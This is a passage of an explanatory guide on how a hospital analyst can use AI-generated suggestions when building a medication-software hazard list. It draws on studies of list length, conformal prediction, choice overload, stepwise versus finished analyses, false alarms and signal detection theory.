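| Time spent | 26 seconds longer | 64 shorter to 115 longer |
| Intrinsic load | 0.35 higher | 0.56 lower to 1.24 higher |
| Extraneous load | 0.11 higher | 0.77 lower to 0.97 higher |
| Germane load | 0.17 lower | 0.84 lower to 0.49 higher |

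Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns, and the results fit that pattern. But the experiment does not establish that three suggestions are enough. Every interval includes zero, and with 24 people in each group, the data are also compatible with no change or with intrinsic load rising by more than a point.

The three analyses were also an unusually good set, because the researchers had all nine and could pick the lowest, the median and the highest. A practitioner who asks a model for three candidates gets the first three it writes, which may be much alike. The practitioner can get a similar benefit by asking for a longer list and then for the three items that differ most, but this relies on the model to pick them.

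The times don't carry over to a hazard list either. Six extra analyses took people only about 26 seconds, or roughly four seconds each, so they were clearly reading the overall pattern on a chart and not examining every analysis. The analyst has to check each of twelve possible failures separately, so the total time grows almost in proportion to the length of the list.

### Lists that lengthen with the model's uncertainty

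Extra candidates help more on hard questions, so a list could be short when the model is sure and long when it is not. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for producing such lists. A developer takes cases with known answers, records the probability that the model assigned to the right answer in each, and chooses a cut-off that this probability meets in, say, 90% of cases. For a new case, the list includes every answer whose probability meets the cut-off.

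Suppose the developer has 99 cases and wants 90% coverage. They rank the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that probability is 0.15, the list for a new case contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The list has one item if the model gives one answer 0.97, and three if it gives four answers 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

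Cresswell and colleagues ran an early test of whether such lists help people. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what type of thing a name in a sentence refers to. A third had no help, a third saw a classifier's top three labels, and a third saw a list whose length depended on the classifier's uncertainty. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and told people how often that was. The variable lists were shorter, with 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average.

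People with variable lists were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, 59% of their answers were right, compared with 55%. They were not consistently faster. (The classifier's own top answer was right 67% of the time on that task, so people with either kind of list did worse than the model alone. The same was true of the task with names.)

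The variable lists may have helped because they were shorter, or because their length showed people which cases were difficult. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Accuracy was lower on cases with long lists even for people who had no list, so the cases themselves were harder.

A larger study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), separates the effect of list length from that of difficulty. It had 2,751 people sort images into 16 categories, using lists of suggested categories that varied in length for each image. Among images of similar difficulty, except very easy ones, people were more likely to be right when the list was shorter, provided it still contained the right answer. This is fairly strong evidence that extra wrong options themselves reduce accuracy.

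In the same study, people who had to choose from the list did better than people who could also go outside it. Limiting people to the model's suggestions would be a mistake for a hazard list. The image task had 16 known categories and one right answer, whereas the model had not proposed the most important item on the analyst's list, the night-time gap in pharmacy cover.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, analyse what a person can properly conclude from such a list, using the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. A coverage of 95% is an average over many patients, so it isn't the chance that a particular patient's list contains the right diagnosis, which may be much lower for some kinds of patient. The list also doesn't rank its items or reflect anything that the doctor knows and the model doesn't, such as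 what the patient said.

As a result, sensible people can use the same list in different ways. Suppose that before seeing the list the doctor gives condition A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6, and that the list contains only B and C. A doctor who uses the list to check their own view might share 95% between B and C in the original proportions, which gives B 63%, C 32% and A 5%. A doctor who treats the list as the only possibilities might give B and C 50% each and rule out A. A cautious doctor might choose the treatment whose worst outcome across B and C is least bad, even if that means treating the less likely condition. Hullman and colleagues conclude that only very cautious decision-makers have a clearly best strategy, which is to guard against the worst case. For everyone else, the right use depends on what they already know. The researchers do identify one clear benefit, that a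 short list saves attention when there are hundreds of possible answers, too many for a person to consider.

The analyst can't get a guarantee of this kind from a chatbot. Conformal prediction needs past cases with known answers, and nobody has a stock of hospital systems with every possible failure listed. The usual version also assumes a single right answer, so a long list means uncertainty, whereas a long hazard list might just mean that the system has many hazards. The analyst can still borrow the idea that the list's length should vary, with perhaps two candidates for a simple login screen and ten for the handling of lost connections.

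### Choice overload

A long list may also discourage people. *Choice overload* occurs when more options leave people less satisfied, less confident or less likely to choose at all. In its best-known demonstration, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but 30% of the people who had a choice of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who had a choice of 24 (Jarrett, 2009, *Is less always more?*).

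Another experiment in the same paper is closer to professional work. According to AcaWiki's summary of *When Choice is Demotivating*, students could write an essay for extra credit, choosing from a list of either 6 or 30 topics. Those with the short list were more likely to write one, and their essays were better.

A later meta-analysis, *Can there ever be too many options?* (Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder, 2010), combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants and found a mean overload effect of "virtually zero". Results varied considerably between experiments, but the researchers could not identify any conditions sufficient to produce overload. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) identified four factors that make overload more likely: a difficult decision task, a complex set of options, uncertainty about one's own preferences,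 and a wish to minimise effort. When the researchers took these into account, the overall effect was significant.

The two results are compatible. If extra options harm people in some settings and help them in others, the average effect can be close to zero. A meta-analysis that sorts old experiments by such factors may fit its explanation to the results it already has. Still, the four factors are plausible, and an analyst can look for them.

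All four can arise in the hospital. The task is difficult if the committee meets in an hour. The options are complex if each candidate combines a different cause, screen and kind of harm. An analyst who has not written their own list may not be sure what they are looking for, and late on a Friday they may mainly want to be finished. The analyst also has to justify every item to a committee. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 598 people chose among restaurants, charities and music downloads. Jarrett reports that having to justify the choice was the only condition tested that strengthened the effect.

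*Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the number of options in smaller steps. In it, 240 students rated pictures of ceramic mugs and imagined buying one. Each group of 40 saw 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 mugs. The more mugs students saw, the more they agreed that there were too many options, that the decision was overwhelming and that they were confused. Satisfaction rose up to 12 mugs and then declined.

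Madadi Asl and colleagues explain the peak with a measure of how clearly people prefer some options to others. They convert each person's ratings into choice probabilities and subtract the entropy of those probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) from its maximum, log₂ N for N options. With four mugs, the result is 0 if a person is indifferent between them and 2 if the person is certain about one. More options raise the maximum, but past a certain point people's ratings no longer separate the options well. The measure calculated from the students' ratings was highest at 12 mugs, and a curve fitted to it peaked at about 13.

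The study by Madadi Asl and colleagues does not establish 12 as the ideal length for a list of AI suggestions. The researchers measured satisfaction by asking students whether they would have picked their top-rated mug if they were buying one, which is closer to decisiveness than to satisfaction. The groups also differed in age. In the groups with 4 and 20 mugs, 72.5% of the students were between 18 and 23, compared with 22.5% in the group with 24 mugs. The researchers themselves expect the best number to vary with the person and the task.

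More fundamentally, nearly all of this research concerns people who pick one thing they like, whereas the analyst keeps every candidate that is true and relevant, and can be right or wrong about each. Overload matters to the analyst mainly because tiredness and confusion slow the checks, and the rule above then gives a shorter list. More options may also have a benefit, since laboratory experiments have found that they can strengthen the sense of agency (see the section on control).

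### Setting the number for the hospital list

The analyst can ask for candidates in batches, each about one part of the system, and check each batch before requesting the next, so they don't have to choose a total at the start. Five is a convenient batch size because it is large enough for a rough tally. If a check takes 4 minutes and a useful item is worth 20 minutes, a batch with two or more useful items justifies another, and a batch with none is a reason to move on. A batch with exactly one breaks even, so the analyst can do either without losing much.

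Suppose the analyst starts with the screens where doctors enter orders. The first five candidates include three useful ones and the next five include one, so the analyst stops. For lost connections, three batches of five bring three, two and no useful items. For the login screen, the only batch brings none. The analyst has now checked 30 candidates in two hours and found nine useful ones. Before closing the list, the analyst goes through each stage of an order again, looking only for failures that could kill someone and not using the tally to decide when to stop.

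Asking for suggestions in separate batches also keeps unchecked ones out of the file. If the analyst asks for forty at once and stops checking at fifteen, the other twenty-five stay in the file, and a colleague in a hurry may paste them into the report.

A reviewer can learn a lot from a record of which candidates the analyst checked, in what order, and with what result. If the last few were all useful, the analyst probably stopped too early. If the last ten were all useless, the analyst went on too long, which wasted time but did no harm to the list. If the analyst kept every candidate in a long list, the reviewer should ask to see the evidence for some of the later ones. After three or four projects, the analyst can use these records to work out how quickly candidates lose their value in this kind of work, and replace the invented 0.8 and 0.85 with those figures.

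## A finished analysis or one built in steps

With the batches of five from the last section, the analyst builds the assessment in steps, picking a part of the system, asking about it, judging the reply and moving on. The analyst could instead describe the system once, ask the model for the complete risk assessment, and then read and correct it. Both ways can produce the same content, but the analyst does different work.

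Ma and colleagues built two tools, one that gives a finished analysis and one in which the analysis is built in steps. The effort and ownership ratings in the first section come from their experiment, which is the closest available test of the two approaches.

### Four ways to prepare for a negotiation

Each participant represented a fictional aid organisation that wanted to bring food to a refugee camp. The camp's commander, a militia member, wanted his guards to distribute the food immediately, with rations for militia members and their families. The organisation insisted on choosing the recipients itself and would not give resources to anyone linked to the militia. The facts were spread across 15 documents, including emails, meeting minutes, a donor's rules and messages from refugees, and some of the claims conflicted. Participants had 15 minutes to read 6,977 words. Finishing meant reading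 465 words a minute with no time for notes, so nearly everyone had to skim or skip something.

One group had only the documents and a notepad. A second group also had a chatbot that could draw on all the documents. The other two groups had the chatbot and a preparation sheet, which followed a framework that humanitarian negotiators use. The sheet had sections for what each side wants and why, where they agree and clash, and what a deal could look like.

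For one of these groups, an AI model had filled in the whole sheet in advance and linked its claims to the source passages. The other group started with an empty sheet. As each participant talked to the chatbot, the software sorted the points that came up into the right cells and highlighted one area that the conversation had not yet developed. It added new material to empty cells without the participant's approval, but it showed changes to filled cells as proposals that the participant could apply or reject.

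Participants then lost access to the documents and answered ten questions in 17 minutes, with their notes, chats and sheets still available. Two frontline negotiators had listed the points that a good answer could contain, and an AI model checked which of these points each answer covered. Coverage is the average percentage of points covered across nine of the questions.

| Average result | No AI | Chat | Finished sheet | Stepwise sheet |
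|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 181 | 260 | 206 | 153 |
| Overall coverage | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Coverage of risks to the proposed deal | 34.5% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 36.9% |
| Mental effort of preparing (1–7) | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| Decision agency (1–7) | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

The three AI groups together covered 3.65 points more than the group without AI, and the two groups with a sheet covered 2.36 points more than the chat group. These gains are small, at 0.25 and 0.16 standard deviations, and even the best group mentioned only a third of the points. The stepwise group covered 3.19 points more than the finished-sheet group, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.14 points fewer to 6.52 points more. Stepwise work may well produce better preparation, but this estimate is too uncertain to confirm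 it.

The row on risks matters most for a hazard list, and no AI tool detectably improved it. Ma and colleagues note that the framework had no section for risks to the deal, and they argue that a framework directs attention to what it names. That is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. The framework covered the other eight topics, yet it brought a detectable gain over plain chat on only two of them, the commander's non-negotiable demands and the main conflicts.

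### Effort, questions and ownership

Preparing felt harder with the finished sheet than with the stepwise one, and the difference is reliable. Ma and colleagues suggest that the finished sheet added to the reading participants already had to do, whereas the stepwise group took in the analysis in smaller portions at their own pace. They did not test this explanation.

Neither sheet was detectably easier than working without AI. The researchers compared the unaided group only with all three AI groups pooled, and found almost no difference in effort. A rough comparison based on their published averages and standard deviations puts effort in the stepwise group 0.22 points below the unaided group, with an interval from about 0.47 lower to 0.03 higher. A stepwise tool could save a little effort, but this result isn't a good enough reason to adopt one.

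The finished sheet also led people to ask the chatbot less. Only 63% of that group used it, compared with 82% of the chat group and 91% of the stepwise group. The researchers counted four kinds of analytic request, covering the user's own side, the commander, how the two sides compare, and strategy. Stepwise users made an average of 2.4 of these kinds of request, compared with 1.0 for users with the finished sheet. In the chat group, 79% of users asked for help with reading, such as a summary or an explanation of a passage.

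Users of the finished sheet had less reason to ask for this analysis because the sheet already contained much of it, while the stepwise sheet stayed empty until somebody asked. The stepwise tool therefore may not have made people think more. Each additional kind of request was associated with 2.66 more points of coverage, but keen participants may have both asked more and written more.

Only 72 of the 2,992 messages (2.4%) asked the AI to check, defend, correct or support a claim. This figure understates how much checking went on, because participants could also follow a link to the source passage or look the point up in the documents without typing a message. But with 15 minutes and 7,000 words to read, they had little time for either.

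Directing the analysis did not make people feel more in control of their preparation than receiving it did. Ownership, already lower with AI than without, was lower again with a sheet than with plain chat (by 0.23 standard deviations). The discussion section of the paper singles out the stepwise group as having the lowest ownership. Its average was indeed the lowest, but the gap between 5.10 and 5.23 is well within chance, so the experiment gives no reason to rank the two sheets. (Why ownership falls, and what restores it, is a matter for the section on owning the result.)

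The experiment's largest weakness is that only 800 of the 1,712 people who entered it ended up in the analysis. The completion rate was 55% in the chat group, 48% without AI and 45% in each group with a sheet. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable after half the people have left. If people who found the sheet confusing gave up, the results from those who stayed would make it look better than it is. The remaining groups were similar in age, education and experience, which is somewhat reassuring. The comparison between the two sheets is also safer than the others, because the same share of people dropped out of both groups.

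The participants were not professional negotiators, and nearly half had no negotiating experience. Without AI, participants scored 2.62 points higher on case coverage for each step up a four-step experience scale. With AI, experience made no detectable difference. Practitioners who already know the field may therefore gain less from any of these tools than the averages suggest.

### What the AI material replaces

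A finished analysis seems to have made work easier in a study of English mental health services. Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, surveyed 131 clinicians who do first assessments of new patients. Some patients refer themselves through a chatbot called Limbic Access. It asks about their symptoms, chooses further questionnaires based on the answers, and sends the clinician a structured report with the patient's risk level, questionnaire scores and most likely problems. Other patients come through a family doctor or a phone call, often with little more than basic details and a few lines of free text.

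The clinicians rated their recent assessments, with and without the AI report, on five questions adapted from the NASA-TLX. On a scale from 0 to 6, cognitive load averaged 3.5 with the report and 3.9 without it. Mental demand, time pressure and negative feelings were lower with the report, but reported effort was not reliably lower. They felt better prepared and found it easier to finish within the appointment.

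This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because patients were not randomly assigned to the two routes, and people who choose to refer themselves through a chatbot may be easier to assess. The clinicians also relied on their memory of the previous 30 days, and the study did not measure whether their assessments were accurate. The lead author works for Limbic, which makes the tool.

Even so, the result needn't conflict with the one from the negotiation experiment. The report gave clinicians answers that they would otherwise have had to get during the appointment, under time pressure. The finished negotiation sheet was added to 15 documents that participants still had and felt they had to read. The comparison groups also differed, since unaided negotiators had all the information, though badly organised, while clinicians without the report started with very little.

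An invented case for the hospital analyst shows how much this matters. Suppose the manual for the new software has 60 pages, which take two minutes each, or two hours in all. A finished analysis of the manual takes 15 minutes to read, and looking up the page behind each of its 12 claims takes another 4 minutes per claim. If the analysis replaces the manual, the analyst spends 63 minutes and saves almost an hour. If the analyst has to know the manual anyway, because the committee will ask about it, the analysis adds at least 15 minutes to the two hours. (The saving has a price, since an analyst who reads only the 12 passages will not notice what the analysis left out.)

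### When the reply changes the subject

Effort also depends on whether the model keeps to what the person is working on. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 finance professionals up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer. The professionals could use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best, as much or as little as they wished. Their prompts averaged 34 words and the replies 404. Valuation experts then graded their reports on 101 subtasks.

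The researchers estimated cognitive load from the transcripts rather than asking people how hard the work felt. They first labelled more than 8,500 places where a subtask came up. They based intrinsic load on ratings of how complex each subtask was, and extraneous load on how poorly the model's replies matched the subtasks in the user's prompts. They used a map of how finance concepts relate to each other to help judge the match. A reply about choosing comparable companies would count as a poor match for a question about future cash flows, though both belong to a valuation.

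Subtasks with more AI-generated content in the report tended to get better grades. Both kinds of load were associated with worse grades. An increase of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a grade about 0.47 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.15 points for intrinsic load. The association with extraneous load was strong among less experienced professionals (0.61 points) and too weak to be reliable among the more experienced (0.22).

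Lepine and colleagues also found that, among the model behaviors they examined, changing the subtask best predicted lower quality, typically when the model brought in work the user had not asked about. Wandering into loosely related concepts and leaving out part of the request did not predict quality once the researchers accounted for subtask changes. When the professionals themselves raised several closely related subtasks in one prompt, however, their grades tended to be higher. Added complexity seems to do less harm when the user chooses it.

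This doesn't establish that distracting replies caused the bad grades. A subtask that is hard in a way the ratings missed could confuse the professional and also lead the model to give a distracting reply. A reply that misses the point may also lower the grade because it contains nothing useful, without tiring anyone. But the pattern is consistent with the complaints about badly timed suggestions in the second section. It also fits *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), which compared three levels of AI help with note-taking and found that the level of help affected students' extraneous load but had no significant effect on intrinsic load.

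A finished analysis repeatedly changes the subject because it is meant to cover every part, whether or not the reader is ready. If the analysis is built in steps, the person can set the order, as long as the model doesn't keep adding topics.

### Showing a finished analysis in stages

The model can also write the whole analysis and let the reader open it one part at a time. Lepine and colleagues recommend that AI assistants answer the question at hand and put everything else in sections that the user can open or ignore. The assistant would keep track of which subtasks the user is working on and offer anything outside them as an option. The researchers did not build or test such a system.

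The best evidence on presenting material in steps comes from teaching. *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons* summarises a meta-analysis by Rey and colleagues of 56 studies and 7,713 people. Splitting a lesson into short segments that learners start themselves reduced cognitive load by 0.23 standard deviations and helped learners apply the material to new problems. It also made them take considerably longer. A pause gives people time to process one part before the next arrives. This is useful for an analyst too, but a busy analyst may not have the extra time.

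Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested a task closer to checking AI output. They had 125 students each review ten AI solutions to school maths problems and say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One group saw each solution as continuous text. Another group clicked through it one step at a time, with the important numbers highlighted in colour and a summary of the problem alongside. The second group judged 80.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for the first, and took about as long.

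Those percentages are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so anyone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Finding the faulty step is a better test, and the difference there was larger, at 79.3% against 66.1%.

Showing one step at a time probably didn't make the difference. A third version presented the solution as lines of simplified program code, with the same highlighting and summary but not one step at a time. Students who used it did about as well (82.5% correct, and 80.1% for finding the step). Highlighting and keeping the problem in view may account for most of the difference. Both are easy to ask a model for and add no clicking.

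Breaking an analysis into steps can also make people feel more in control without making them better at finding mistakes. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 18 people analysed data with three AI tools in turn. One was a chat that produced the whole answer, and the other two broke the work into parts that people could edit. Of those two, one went step by step, and the other showed the assumptions for the entire task, then a plan, then the code. The researchers chose tasks on which the AI always made two mistakes unless somebody intervened.

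People felt more in control with the two editable tools than with the chat, and found it easier to check and correct the AI. They did not finish faster or succeed more often. In 31 of 108 attempts, people said they were done while a mistake remained. This happened 13 times with the chat, 10 with the three-part tool and 8 with the step-by-step tool, a difference that could easily be chance.

The ratings of control don't necessarily contradict the flat results for decision agency in the negotiation experiment, because the questions were different. Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked about control over the AI's analysis, and their participants could compare all three tools after using them. Ma and colleagues asked about control over people's own preparation, and each person had used only one tool.

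Working in steps also caused practical problems. When participants changed an early assumption, the software regenerated everything below it and discarded their later edits, so some avoided going back. A few preferred plain chat because it took less thought. Most of the 12 people who tried *AdaLens* (2026), a tool for watching and redirecting an AI data analysis as it runs, liked steering the analysis directly, but two pointed out that this works only for someone who keeps up with the AI's progress.

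### Which way for the hospital list

A finished assessment covers every part of the system that the model identified, whereas an analyst who builds the list in steps may run out of time before filling in the pharmacy stage. A finished assessment is also quick to get, because the analyst writes only one request. An experienced hospital pharmacist, who would recognise most of the failures at a glance, might reasonably start from one.

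For most analysts, building the analysis in steps is the better default. They have to know the system anyway to defend the hazard list in front of the committee, so a finished assessment would mostly be extra reading. Working on one stage at a time keeps related facts together, and the finance study suggests that this matters most to people with less experience. The expected gain is modest, since nobody has shown that either way produces a better list, and the effort ratings differed by less than half a point out of seven.

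The analyst should draw up the framework before asking the AI for anything, using the list of failures they wrote on their own. It could have a row for each stage of an order: the doctor enters it, the software sends it, a pharmacist reviews it, the pharmacy prepares the drug and a nurse gives it. Some failures belong to no single stage, so the framework should also have rows for staffing, training and system downtime. A row for staffing at each hour of the day would probably have exposed the missing night pharmacist. One row should be left for failures that don't fit anywhere else.

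The analyst then fills in one row at a time and tells the model to keep to that row. The model can mention a point about another stage in a single line at the end of its response, and the analyst decides when to follow it up. Only the analyst adds entries to the table, which is stricter than the stepwise tool in the experiment. If a later discovery changes an earlier row, for example that the software does not resend orders automatically after all, the analyst rereads the rows that relied on it instead of asking the model to regenerate the table.

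A finished analysis is still the right choice for material that the analyst would otherwise never read, such as four hundred old incident reports from other hospitals. The analyst should ask for a reference for each claim, with the relevant words highlighted, and for the reports to be grouped by stage to match the rows of the table. A finished analysis also makes sense when the committee meets in an hour. The analyst should then first examine the stages where a mistake could kill someone, and tell the committee which stages nobody has examined.

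## Checking the list for wrong and missing items

The analyst now has a table with a row for each stage of a drug order, containing failures they thought of and failures the model proposed. Some of the model's candidates will be wrong, and some real failures will be missing. The analyst can test the candidates listed, but finding missing failures takes a different kind of work because nothing in the table marks them.

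### Checking one candidate

Suppose the model proposes "Connection loss may cause duplicate orders". To check this suggestion, the analyst has to understand it, test it against evidence, compare it with what they already have, and decide whether to keep it.

To understand a suggestion, the analyst needs to restate it as a cause, an event and a harm. For example, a ward's computer loses the network just after a doctor sends an order, the software sends the order again when the connection returns, and a nurse gives the patient two doses. Some suggestions are too vague to restate this way. "Data integrity problems may affect patient safety" could never turn out to be false, so the analyst should ask the model for a specific case or drop the suggestion.

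To test the candidate, the analyst works out what they would see if it were true, and then looks for it. The best test here is to send an order in a trial copy of the software, unplug the network cable, plug it back in and count the orders that reach the pharmacy. The manual is the next best source. A model can write a fluent explanation for a false candidate as easily as for a true one, so its explanation is not evidence. Very few people in the negotiation experiment asked the model to double-check its answer. Doing so may expose a slip, but the second answer needs the same test as the first.

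The analyst then compares the candidate with their own list and with the items they have already accepted. If it repeats an item, they merge the two. If another candidate describes orders vanishing when the connection drops, the two conflict, so the analyst knows that at least one of them is wrong.

The analyst can keep the candidate, reword it, reject it or leave it open. Leaving it open is reasonable when nobody can run the test before the committee meets, because keeping or rejecting it would then be a guess. An open item goes to the committee with a note on what is still unknown and who will find out.

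### False alarms

Researchers have measured how many AI suggestions fail when checked in usability inspection, where experts look for problems that would trip up a program's users. Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, used 16 screenshots of a prototype that helps hospital staff assess how ill a child in intensive care is. Four experienced inspectors examined the screenshots separately, without AI. GPT-4o (through ChatGPT) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now well behind the best models, received the same screenshots. The researchers then judged every report.

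| | Four inspectors together | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 108 | 76 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9 (8%) | 13 (17%) | 18 (18%) |
| Repeats of a problem already reported | 27 | 8 | 30 |
| Different real problems | 72 | 55 | 52 |

The inspectors' gap with ChatGPT is statistically reliable, but their gap with Gemini is not. The inspectors also varied. One raised no false alarms, and another raised five in 35 reports.

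The inspectors' false alarms were mostly requests for extra features, such as searching by reviewer. Several of the models' false alarms concerned things that a still image can't show, such as whether a search box signals that it is working or whether a field accepts a negative heart rate. Others were misreadings, as when Gemini reported that two buttons of the same colour were different shades of green.

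A quick way to find such false alarms is to check whether the model had the information to support each candidate. If the analyst gave it only a description of the menus, a candidate about what the server does after a lost connection is a guess. It may be a good guess, and it is worth testing if the harm would be serious, but its confident wording is not evidence that it is right.

The 17% and 18% figures don't apply to a hazard list, because looking at a screenshot settles most disputes about it, while a hazard such as "staff may ignore the warning" is much harder to refute. Newer models may also raise fewer false alarms.

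### Two kinds of error

A person who checks a list can keep an item that is unsound (false or irrelevant) or drop one that is sound. How often they make each mistake depends on the share of sound items they accept (the hit rate, H) and the share of unsound items they accept (the false-alarm rate, F).

In an invented example, a list has 20 items, of which 5 are sound. A careful reviewer accepts 90% of the sound items and 20% of the unsound ones, and so keeps an average of 4.5 sound and 3 unsound items, which makes 60% of the kept items sound. When tired, the same reviewer still accepts 90% of the sound items but now accepts 40% of the unsound ones, and so keeps an average of 10.5 items, of which only 43% are sound.

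*Signal detection theory*, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, splits this change into two parts. It assumes that good items seem more convincing to the reviewer on average than bad ones, that the two groups overlap, and that the reviewer accepts every item that seems convincing enough to pass some threshold. The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two group averages, which reflects how well the reviewer tells good items from bad. The measure *c* is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and it is negative when the reviewer accepts items readily and positive when they are cautious.

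Both measures follow from H and F. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) ≈ 1.28, z(0.4) ≈ −0.25 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84. Put the average for sound items at d′/2, the average for unsound items at −d′/2 and the threshold at c. The share of sound items above the threshold then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of unsound items gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding them, gives

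d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

For the careful reviewer, d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 ≈ 2.12 and c = −0.5(1.28 − 0.84) ≈ −0.22. The last column of the table adds a reviewer who tells items apart as well as the careful one but accepts them as readily as the tired one.

| | Careful | Tired | Only more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items accepted (H) | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Unsound items accepted (F) | 20% | 40% | 29% |
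| Items kept, out of 20 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Share of kept items that are sound | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| c | −0.22 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

The lenient reviewer accepts more unsound items than the careful one, but also a few more sound ones. The tired reviewer accepts twice as many unsound items as the careful one and no more sound ones, because their d′, the ability to tell sound items from unsound ones, has also fallen. A lenient reviewer needs a stricter standard, while a tired one needs a break or better evidence.

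Extra candidates also do more harm when the reviewer can make mistakes. In the invented figures used earlier to set the list's length, the first nine candidates contained about four useful items and the first twenty about five. At the careful reviewer's rates, the last eleven candidates add roughly one sound item and two unsound ones to the result.

How strict the reviewer should be depends on how much harm each error does. The reviewer should keep an item if its chance of being sound is greater than K / (K + D), where K is the harm from keeping an unsound item and D is the harm from dropping a sound one. Suppose an unsound item wastes 15 minutes of the committee's time, and missing a failure that could kill a patient is again as bad as losing 40 hours of the analyst's work. The analyst should then keep any such candidate with more than about a 0.6% chance of being real (15/2,415). If the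 failure would only annoy a doctor, and missing it is as bad as losing 15 minutes, the cut-off is 50%.

An engineer choosing a fix for a live system faces the opposite costs. If a bad fix takes four hours to undo and skipping a good one means spending 20 minutes looking for another, the engineer should be at least 92% sure before applying a fix. Because the right threshold depends on these costs, a negative c is not a fault in itself.

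### Equal accuracy, different thresholds

People's accuracy can stay the same even when they become more or less ready to accept suggestions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people puzzles of 16 words each and asked whether a given theme was present. Some themes were false but had a few words that seemed to fit. People did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without.

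One group had no help. A second saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time. A third saw the recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a fourth saw it with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth had those tools and the evidence but no recommendation.

The groups did not differ reliably in accuracy or d′, but they did differ in c. It was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation than with no help, 0.21 lower with a recommendation and exploring tools, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. The group without a recommendation stayed close to the people who had no help. They were also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with the bare recommendation. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′, but their c was no different, so knowledge did not protect them from the shift. (They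 were not professionals, though, so this says little about hospital pharmacists.)

It is not clear that the shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, did harm. The baseline c in their model was 1.16, which is very cautious, and a reduction of 0.34 still leaves people well on the cautious side. They were probably rejecting many real themes, and a lower threshold would have recovered some of them. The experiment does establish that the way AI presents a suggestion can change a person's standard of evidence without changing their score. A slightly lower threshold might even help with a hazard list, where dropping a real item is usually the worse error, but it would not help with a list of fixes.

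The results from the group that did not shift suggest a way for people to keep their own standard. They can ask the model where to look for evidence on each candidate, without its verdict or reasons, and read those only after they have examined the evidence and reached a view.

### Agreement gets a shorter look

People check least when the AI tells them what they already believe. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed predictions by 283 people about whether university students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, people looked at the student's data, gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The AI was right in 11 cases. Most people also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting in the data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

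People spent 54% as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with their first as when it disagreed. As a test, the researchers also hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of them.

It makes sense to look only briefly at answers on which the person and the AI agree, and to spend more time on the disagreements. People's first answers were right 65.5% of the time and the AI's about 73%, so if their mistakes were unrelated, an answer on which both agreed would be right about 84% of the time. But mistakes are rarely unrelated, because a misleading case tends to mislead everyone. Even at 84%, about one agreed answer in six would be wrong, and people give those errors the least attention.

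The extra time people spent on disagreements did not improve their judgement much. They switched to the AI's answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 34% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. Their final answers were right 72.3% of the time, about the same as the AI alone. Text explanations held people's attention longest, but among people with no AI experience they were almost as persuasive when the AI was wrong (73% switched) as when it was right (77%). In signal detection terms, the text made these people more willing to accept the AI's advice but barely better at telling good advice from bad.

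Time spent is also a poor guide to how well somebody checked. Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, presumably because the slow cases were harder.

Some of the model's suggestions will match the list the analyst wrote before asking, and those items will feel settled, but they may still be wrong. For example, duplicate orders could appear on both lists because both rely on the mistaken assumption that the software resends orders automatically. An item on both lists should go through the same test as any other.

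### What checking costs

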